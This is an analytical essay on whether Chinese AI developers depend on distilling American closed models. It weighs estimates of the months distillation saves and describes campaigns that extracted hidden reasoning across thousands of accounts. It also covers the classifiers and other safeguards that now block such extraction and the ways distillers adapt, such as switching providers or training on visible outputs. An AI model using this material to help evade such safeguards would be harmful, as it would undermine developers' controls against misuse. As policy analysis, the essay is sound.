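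The formula also simplifies by using one growth rate for leaders and followers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement in efficiency comes from better data and from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. Those methods help the leader most, so the lead would be longer than the formula gives. Better data could help the follower more if the follower can buy it cheaply after someone else has paid to develop it.

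### How IFP may have reached 6.5 months

IFP calculates that compute alone would put Chinese models 13 months behind and that distillation reduces the gap by 6.5 months, which matches the observed gap of about 6.5 months. This match would be strong evidence if IFP had estimated all three numbers independently. If IFP instead calculated the reduction from distillation by subtracting the observed gap from 13 months, the numbers had to match, and the match is not evidence for the estimate.

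According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated the effect of distillation against experiments, which suggests an independent estimate. 80,000 Hours describes something closer to a subtraction, in which compute implies a gap of 13 months, China's actual gap is smaller, and distillation accounts for the difference.

The experiments leave room for very different estimates. Epoch AI used the same R1 results to compare the distilled students with models that had reached similar scores through more pre-training. Distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. At $g = 13$, a threefold saving equals five months and a hundredfold saving more than 21. The choice of test changes the estimate by more than the entire difference IFP wants to explain, so the observed gap may well have influenced its choice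 of 6.5, even if IFP didn't simply subtract.

Attributing the full 6.5-month remainder to distillation would overstate its effect. The remainder would include anything else that brings Chinese developers closer to the frontier than their compute suggests, such as published research, hired staff, stolen secrets, cheap training data and uncounted chips. Errors in measuring the gap would also affect it. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for models held back puts Chinese developers nine months behind. If the expected lead is 13 months, that leaves four months for distillation and the other factors combined.

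The remainder could also be too small. If American developers have better researchers as well as more chips, they should be more than 13 months ahead, and followers must somehow be saving more than 6.5 months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some evidence that American developers do have better researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

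### Other estimates

Epoch AI judges that distillation probably cuts compute several-fold but not tenfold. Besides the R1 results, it relies on Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch treats that reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. It also cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests, particularly those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

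A three- to sixfold saving would equal about five to eight months at $g = 13$, so Epoch's judgement is compatible with IFP's fourfold estimate. But both rely on the R1 experiments, and Epoch calls its evidence patchy. Epoch also notes that using fewer training tokens and having fewer parameters are different savings, and that neither translates directly into compute.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which reports his estimate, puts the gap at three to six months, so distillation would save slightly less than that. Khan and IFP agree on the proportion, but IFP expects Chinese developers without distillation to be 13 months behind, compared with at most a year on Khan's figures.

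Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure, saying the gap would grow from between three and six months to about nine if American companies' new defences hold Chinese developers back further. It mentions a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with these defences, but does not say who estimated the nine months. The article also says that tighter rules on renting chips abroad could push the gap to nine months, so some of the added three to six months may be due to those rules rather than the defences.

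ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any help from American advances. It adds IFP's estimate, and a little for other savings, to a public gap of six to seven months, so its figure isn't an independent check on IFP's. The figure also leaves out the two months that ChinaTalk itself adds for models held back from release, which would bring the total to more than 15 months.

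Other writers convert compute into months differently. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage equals a lead of one to two years. Epoch's average gap is seven months, so distillation and all other savings would account for the remaining five to 17 months. The AI Futures Project expects a lead of only three to six months despite a fivefold American compute advantage. The formula gives 7.5 months for that advantage at $g = 13$, which leaves at most 4.5 months to explain.

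Most of these estimates are compatible with distillation saving three to seven months, but their agreement is weak evidence because they share so many of their sources. The saving could be only a month or two if Chinese developers have more compute than IFP counted or use it better. The higher figures mostly come from attributing to distillation everything that compute doesn't explain.

### Savings other than distillation

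ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole saves somewhat more than 6.5 months, partly because a follower that waits a few months might get the same datasets and training environments for a tenth of the price. (A training environment is a simulated workplace or other setting with tasks that a model can practise on.)

The formula gives an idea of how much this might be worth. Suppose a developer with a budget of $100 million would normally spend $30 million on data and environments and $70 million on compute. At a tenth of the price, the data costs $3 million, and the developer can spend $97 million on compute. That is 39% more, worth about a month and a half at $g = 13$. (The budget is invented, and the saving would be larger for a developer that spent more of its money on data.)

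Followers also save time and compute by copying methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Once one company has shown that something works, others can invest in it with much less risk. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although few details of how it worked were public.

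Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy the results instead.

American developers can also copy Chinese ones. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, the China analyst Kyle Chan described several efficiency advances by Chinese developers. DeepSeek designed a less compute-intensive way to select which parts of a long text a model attends to, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot built a different design that can handle up to a million tokens with much less compute and memory. These advances are good evidence that Chinese developers do more than imitate,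 but they shorten the gap only while American developers, who can read the same papers, don't use them. Distillation is more one-sided, since a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools, as well as distillation. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies can do something about it. Anthropic, too, attributes the closeness of Chinese models to a combination of talent, loopholes in chip controls and distillation.

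These causes interact, so their effects can't be separated and added up. More chips allow a follower to train a larger student, which can learn more from the same teacher. Good researchers can also choose better questions for the teacher, so the months that distillation saves depend partly on the follower's own skill. In Interconnects, Lambert describes the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February as "very mixed". A single estimate in months for all of Chinese AI averages over developers with different skills and methods, who may benefit by very different amounts.

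*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without closed American models. It grants that the outputs of these models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, especially when developers add them during pre-training, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

This is consistent with distillation saving several months. In the formula, losing distillation sets a follower back once, by 6.5 months using IFP's figures. After that, it advances as fast as before if its compute and methods keep improving at the same rate. So a follower could depend on distillation for half of its current position and still keep most of its speed after losing it.

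## What happened to developers who lost or gave up a closed teacher

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder for other developers to collect their models' reasoning. If followers depend heavily on that reasoning, they should now be slowing down, and people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot say that both have slowed. But these reports cover only a few weeks, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to chips at the same time, and Moonshot has already turned to other closed models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, chose to stop using outside teachers, but its policy had ruled out closed ones since 2023.

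### How the companies tightened access

Closed-model developers began by hiding reasoning traces. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer showed customers the full traces. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards covering distillation, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Techzine reports that Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects attempted distillation. A distiller who didn't notice would train on poor examples.

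These measures did not stop distillation. Most of the exchanges in Anthropic's September disclosure took place between May and July. A campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models began in early July, according to the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests in two days from more than 4,000 accounts, iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026) reports. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that one organisation was behind all of it.

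That is only about four requests per account, so a company checking accounts one at a time would probably have missed the campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI now look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI has also tightened its sign-up controls, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

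Anthropic described new safeguards on 12 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that some of them keep reasoning data from moving between accounts, while a classifier screens requests and blocks attempts to extract that data. Anthropic bans persistent offenders or caps their usage. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it refuses, so that repeated attempts cost money even when they fail.

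The companies share their findings so that a group caught by one can't simply start again with another. iXBT reports that OpenAI passed on its findings about the July campaign through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or route them to weaker models, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. One researcher believes that the newest models also leave a statistical fingerprint in their answers, which could help the owner later identify a model trained on them.

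### How much the safeguards stopped

Distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before, according to Anthropic figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often automated testers could recover hidden reasoning from its models. Asianet Newsable gives the result of a second, similar test.

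| Company | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, relative to the earlier amount | 100% | 1% to 10% |
| OpenAI | Success in recovering reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success in recovering reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI's first test compares GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for recovering a trace fell from 54% to 0.2%, so a tester needs about 500 attempts per trace instead of about two. If every attempt costs the same, each trace costs about 270 times as much, and the extra attempts give OpenAI many more chances to notice.

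Both companies measured their own defences. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has checked Anthropic's numbers, and that distillers may have moved to another provider rather than given up when attacks on Anthropic's service dropped. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

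Even if the numbers are right, a follower that collects 99% less reasoning may not learn 99% less. If it used to collect a million traces and now gets 10,000, it still has ten times the number of well-chosen examples that were enough for a large gain in competition mathematics in *s1*. Long programming tasks probably need more examples, so the loss there could be greater.

A follower can also train on what customers still see, which OpenAI lists as final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. In agentic coding, the visible actions and the finished code may be most of what a student model needs.

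OpenAI tested how much a teacher's hidden reasoning adds. Its researchers fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained student on either the visible material or the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The students trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable. After further reinforcement learning, they kept their advantage when they could use a lot of compute per answer.

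This supports OpenAI's decision to protect the traces. But the experiment measures what the exact reasoning adds to the visible material, while the dependence prediction is about everything a teacher contributes. A follower could lose the traces and still keep most of the benefit. The advantage after reinforcement learning was also reported at higher computing budgets, so it may have been small or absent at lower ones. That would fit DeepSeek's finding with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning can replace much of what examples teach.

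The safeguards also cost the American companies business. Anthropic says it has turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic, The Tribune reports. At a hypothetical average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic says its classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. With a hypothetical 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly refused requests daily. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions.

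These costs give each company a reason not to adopt the strictest possible safeguards, especially if its competitors do less. A developer that blocks a distiller immediately loses the revenue, and the distiller can switch to a rival.

### Government action

The American government has mostly supported the U.S. companies with warnings. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. Their recommendations for reducing the problem aren't binding on companies.

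The three agencies also claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, which is much stronger than the evidence in their summary supports. They put the amount extracted at billions of tokens over almost two years, which could be less than the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set of a single open model, Olmo 3, or dozens of times more. They also say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3, which DeepSeek denies having done deliberately. The public summary doesn't settle the matter, though the agencies may have classified evidence that does.

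According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, with penalties as severe as those for violating chip export controls. A ban would be hard to enforce against companies in China. It would have more effect on the resellers and cloud companies that give them access to American models, because many of those do business in the United States.

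Beijing has given Chinese companies no reason to stop distilling. On 1 August *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, rejected the charge that distillation is theft and presented it as a legitimate practice that keeps AI open to the world. AI Under Heaven sees a contradiction with the party's current five-year plan, which calls for technological self-reliance, but suggests that officials may accept dependence now as a route to independence later.

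### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Two people told Reuters that the model is behind schedule, and one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters via The Business Times).

GLM-5.5 is also a very large model, with about 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. So far only Zhipu has said this, but if it is true, the company can still improve its models through its own engineering.

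The safeguards have also slowed Moonshot, according to a person familiar with the company. As training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has previously credited Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture.

If Reuters' source is right, Moonshot's change of teachers suggests that its engineers still find distillation worth the effort, even though they have a strong model of their own. It also means that Moonshot has not gone without a closed teacher, so we can't tell from its progress what would happen if it did.

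In an SBS report, employees of Chinese AI companies were gloomier, saying that distilling the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible. "We're finished," said a researcher at a major technology company, who added that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training. However, the report also covered a second problem, which may be more serious.

### The American rule on overseas computing

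Chinese companies that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips have been renting them in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this, and it took effect on 19 November. A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than that of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The Business Times reports that operators already providing such services have 90 days to obtain licences, which gives them until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

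A cluster of 750 H100s is large enough for serious research. It could have run R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in about six days, assuming similar performance per chip. But a model with 3 trillion parameters needs far more compute, most of it for pre-training, so the rule mainly affects flagship models.

Moonshot is especially exposed to a loss of overseas computing because it rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would come out around January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the interval between releases to a year or more and delay K4 to about the middle of 2027.

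This forecast of a six-month delay is about chips, and the source didn't attribute the delay to losing Claude or GPT as teachers. The forecast is also conditional, because the rule requires licences rather than banning all rental, and Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe.

Zhipu first aimed to release GLM-5.5 in November, then apparently hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year. If Reuters' source is right, the safeguards are partly responsible for this first delay. The rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, so it has an alternative that Moonshot seems to lack.

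News reports often combine the two causes. Tom's Hardware, for example, cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to chips, but doesn't mention that Reuters' source partly blamed the safeguards.

The rule seems to have affected the market quickly. SBS reports that Moonshot withdrew from a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. MiniMax's chief executive told staff on 20 November that the company would move faster to adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

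Chinese chips can't easily fill the gap. American export restrictions keep China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the best production equipment, which limits how many chips it can make. Each chip is also much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs up to 50 quadrillion.

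### What a few weeks of delays can show

Reuters and The Information both report that the safeguards have had some effect, and both have experience covering companies that disclose little. But Reuters bases each of its main claims about causes on a single anonymous source. The two reports also came out within a day of each other and may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were clearly independent.

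The people quoted may also have reasons to blame the safeguards, since an employee might rather blame American restrictions for a late model than a failed training run. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, and developers often run into trouble when they train a model much larger than their last. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell how late GLM-5.5 would have been with unlimited access to Claude.

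Reuters published its report on 26 November, before Zhipu's original target month had ended. A slip from November to the end of the year would be a delay of about a month, and the safeguards explain only part of it. That is much less than the three to seven months that most estimates attribute to distillation, but the two numbers measure different things because the estimates assume that a follower has no distilled data at all.

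Zhipu still has data from before the crackdown. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in June and July alone, and Zhipu may have kept much of what it learned from them. The same is probably true of Moonshot and Alibaba. Losing access would hurt a follower with a large store of answers mainly when it needed skills those answers don't cover. SBS reports an estimate from inside DeepSeek that the gap would grow to nine months if companies completely blocked distillation, which they have not yet done.

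For these reasons, the delays are weak evidence that followers depend on closed teachers, and a lack of delays would have been weak evidence that they don't. Release dates and test results from 2027 should be stronger evidence, if analysts can separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. Comparing companies such as Zhipu and ByteDance might help. Zhipu's own data centre partly protects it from the rule but not from the safeguards. The rule applies to ByteDance, as it does to Chinese companies in general, but the safeguards shouldn't affect it because it no longer distils.

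### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced in 2026 that the company's AI division, Seed, could no longer distil models made outside ByteDance. AI Under Heaven cites a report by The Information that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. It also cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which reported a strategic reason. LatePost paraphrased Zhang as telling staff that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can keep closing the gap but will find it hard to get ahead.

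Both explanations may be true. The first suggests that political pressure can work even on a company the American agencies did not name in their September advisory. ByteDance has more to lose than Zhipu or Moonshot because of its large international business.

Zhang's strategic argument is partly right. A teacher can't demonstrate an ability it doesn't have, and engineers who spend their time collecting its answers have less time to develop their own methods. But a company that distills can still do original research. It could use a teacher to catch up cheaply and spend the savings on its own experiments. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both produced new model designs while, according to Anthropic, collecting Claude's answers on a large scale.

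Other Chinese researchers share Zhang's worry. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have mostly made models more efficient rather than advancing the principles behind them. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distilled Claude because they were short of chips and good data and wanted "just to be fast".

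AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance banned distillation of all closed models in 2023, after earlier distilling from OpenAI. If its staff obeyed that policy, the company's new ban in 2026 removed only open-weight teachers made by other companies, and any slowdown afterwards would show little about the value of Claude as a teacher.

Zhang's decision to talk about Claude may mean that the old policy had not been fully effective, or that some staff wanted to abandon it. Other evidence suggests that ByteDance mostly followed it. Neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the agencies' advisory lists ByteDance among the distillers, and in the tests by Lee and colleagues, ByteDance's Doubao model almost never claimed to be another company's model. This evidence is not conclusive, since a careful distiller could avoid detection and clean its data.

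If ByteDance really has done without closed teachers since 2023, a follower can build competitive models without them. But ByteDance can pay for computing and staff out of the profits from its apps, so its example may not apply to smaller companies. The developers that distil most may do so partly because they can't afford the alternative.

### Substitute teachers

**Other closed models** are the most direct replacement. Google's and Meta's best models rank above every Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware, so Moonshot can still learn from them. The American agencies say Chinese companies had already distilled Google's models, among others. Google also hides its models' full reasoning, so Moonshot may face similar obstacles there. A restriction that covered only Anthropic and OpenAI would probably slow followers and make their models somewhat worse, but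 they could still distill other frontier models.

Open-weight models are easier to use as teachers, because a developer can run them on its own computers without an account that could be banned. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

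If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's February allegations make plausible, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly. Thinking Machines has since released a smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, released several months earlier. This is roughly what one would expect if open-weight teachers help a newer company catch up with other open-weight developers, though the score doesn't show how much any teacher contributed to Inkling 2 Mini.

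Open-weight teachers are much less useful to whoever leads the open-weight field. In late November that was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked open-weight model. This may be why Moonshot turned to Google and Meta.

**A developer's own models** can also supply training examples. Developers have long used this method to make smaller models. In 2019 researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's BERT, an early language model, into a version 40% smaller that kept 97% of its performance, Techzine reports. Making a stronger model this way is harder, but DeepSeek did it with R1. Distilling from its own models is the only kind of distillation that ByteDance still allows.

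**Paid human experts** can write solutions to problems that no available model can solve. The table shows roughly what 800,000 worked solutions, the number in R1's training set, would cost from each source.

| Source | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own model | 5,000 chip-hours, as DeepSeek used, at $2 an hour | $10,000 |
| A closed model | 8,800 tokens per solution at $25 per million tokens | $176,000 |
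| Human experts | Two hours per solution at $100 an hour | $160 million |

The prices and the experts' working time are invented, and the first figure leaves out the cost of building the model. Running another company's open-weight model would cost roughly as much as running one's own. Even if the prices are off by several times, answers from a follower's own model are cheaper than Claude's. The follower uses Claude for problems that its own model rarely or never solves.

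Replacing every example from a closed model with one written by a human expert would be too expensive, but a developer may not need to. It could pay experts to solve only the problems on which its own model always fails, train the model on those solutions to get it started, and then rely on reinforcement learning. At $200 each, 1,000 solutions would cost $200,000, which even a small company could afford. Experts can also write new tasks and the automatic checks that determine whether an attempt has succeeded.

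American developers have to work this way at the frontier, where no better model exists to copy. A follower that lost its closed teachers could do the same, but it would have to discover more on its own, with fewer chips than the companies it was trying to catch.

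## Whether displaced demand makes the followers stronger

Restricting American models would deprive Chinese developers of models they could distill, but it could also send them those models' customers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government barred foreigners from using it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, and its share price rose. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created" (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*).

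People who share this view expect displaced demand to lead to more demand. The open-weight developer can spend the new customers' payments on chips and use their requests as realistic training tasks. Success also attracts investors, staff and programmers who write tools for the model. The next model is better, so more customers switch. Some never go back, because they have built their software around a model that nobody can withdraw.

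Even a small shift in demand could matter to companies this small. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year in the summer of 2026. If 1% of that went to Moonshot, its revenue would double. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". NDTV reports that he cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow American AI with excessive regulation.

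### Who gets paid when a model is free

A company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own servers pays Moonshot nothing. Many customers pay a cloud company to run the model for them. These hosts usually owe the developer no licence fee, according to research by the American firm Rhodium Group described in Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The developer earns money mainly when customers choose its own service. Chan points out in Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after other companies start hosting K3.

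But the other hosts can undercut it. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu began selling its GLM-5.3-Flash model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and published the weights. A day later 12 other hosts were offering it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's tokens had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI's analysis, which 张 summarises in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, found that total use of the model grew by 17% over the same period. Zhipu's own traffic was therefore

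$$1.17 \times \frac{22}{88} \approx 0.29$$

of its earlier level. The model became more popular while its developer lost about 70% of its traffic there.

Epoch AI also estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports that another host was selling access to DeepSeek V4 Pro in mid-September for 87% less than the official price.

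The low price of Chinese models reduces the gain further. Rhodium puts the cost of a standard task at $2 to $4 with the most expensive Claude models and $0.04 to $0.50 with most Chinese frontier models. Suppose a business spends $1 million on Claude at $3 a task, then moves all of that work to a Chinese model at $0.30 a task, which reduces its spending to $100,000. If 8% of that goes to the developer, it receives $8,000. At a gross margin of 25%, about what Zhipu earned on its API in the first half of 2026, that leaves $2,000 for research and other costs.

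The example combines figures from different companies, and some developers would gain much more than it suggests. A customer who bought directly from Moonshot would pay it the full $100,000, and DeepSeek's gross margin on its V4 API may be 70% to 80%. Businesses might also use a cheap model for more tasks. Still, the revenue an American company loses is a very poor estimate of what a Chinese developer gains.

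Usage figures can therefore mislead readers about who earns money. Chinese models processed 46.4% of the tokens on OpenRouter and Anthropic's only 14.8%, but Anthropic received more than half of the spending, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The table gives Rhodium's estimates of annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

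| Developer | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

Epoch AI gives a higher figure for DeepSeek, about $1 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out other income from AI.

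Some of these revenues are growing quickly. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Zhipu's rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Moonshot's was about $200 million in April and $300 million in June, before K3 came out. Open-weight developers can therefore earn substantial revenue, but nearly all of this growth came while customers could still buy American frontier models.

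Developers are also trying to make hosts pay. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3, and that Alibaba is seeking similar deals. In the example above, a 30% share would bring in $30,000 even if Moonshot served none of the requests. Such deals would make displaced demand much more valuable to followers, but the licence could be hard to enforce because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

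### Whether money buys chips

A company needs computing power to serve new customers before their payments can help fund more of it. Less than two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because its chips were close to full capacity. AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter analysis of Chinese AI companies, argues that their capacity to run models limits their API revenue. DeepSeek keeps more than 70% of its computing power for training, according to 张, so serving many more customers itself could leave less for its next model.

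Releasing open weights lets followers save chips by leaving other companies to run their models. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese developers leaving much of this work to overseas cloud companies. Without a revenue-sharing deal, though, a developer gives up the income from those customers. To earn it, the developer has to serve them on chips it could have used for training.

More money would not easily fix the shortage. In January the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Chinese customs officers blocked imports to protect the domestic chip industry. By April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, according to AI Central. Chinese companies bought more than a million less restricted Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, and others smuggled better chips. Their largest source of chips was renting them abroad, which the US rule of November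 2026 now restricts.

They could also buy more Chinese chips, but those are in short supply too, partly because the very fast memory that AI chips need is scarce. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. If the supply of chips is fixed, a richer Moonshot can outbid Zhipu for them, but Chinese developers as a whole don't get any more.

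Model sales also don't pay for most of China's computing power. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. That is 13 times the combined annualised revenue of the seven Chinese developers it studied (the six in the table and the video company Kuaishou). Doubling their model revenue would therefore only modestly increase what the country can spend on data centres, though it could matter a great deal to a start-up such as Moonshot.

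### What more users add to the training data

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that wide use of open models in industry generates real-world data. That data could help followers, since realistic tasks are hard to invent. But a developer sees only the requests that reach its own servers. By mid-September, 78% of GLM-5.3-Flash's tokens on OpenRouter went through hosts other than its developer, Zhipu, which would learn nothing from those sessions unless the hosts shared them.

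The larger followers already have many users. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million a month, Alibaba's Qwen app about 170 million and DeepSeek about 130 million, so a few million more people asking everyday questions would add little. American programmers and professional firms might be more useful, because they would bring tasks that are rarer among the followers' current users, such as repairing large English-language software projects.

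A developer also needs a good answer to a request before it can train on that request. Anthropic says Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi got such answers from Claude. A follower that lost access to Claude could still train on its own model's successful attempts at programming requests, because automatic tests can identify them, but no automatic test can identify a good legal memo or business plan. If a restriction brought a follower new users but also cut off its access to its teacher model, those users would therefore provide less useful data than they would have before.

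### Investors, staff and outside contributors

Investors have given the followers far more money than customers have. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to ifeng. The 2026 total is about seven times their combined annualised revenue. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of the year, so sales could not have covered that spending.

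Displaced demand may help followers most by attracting investment. If a restriction convinced investors that customers were about to switch, a follower could sell shares and pay for its next model before any customers arrived. The money would also help it keep its researchers. An investor told Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that DeepSeek wanted to raise money partly so that it could offer shares to staff while its competitors went public.

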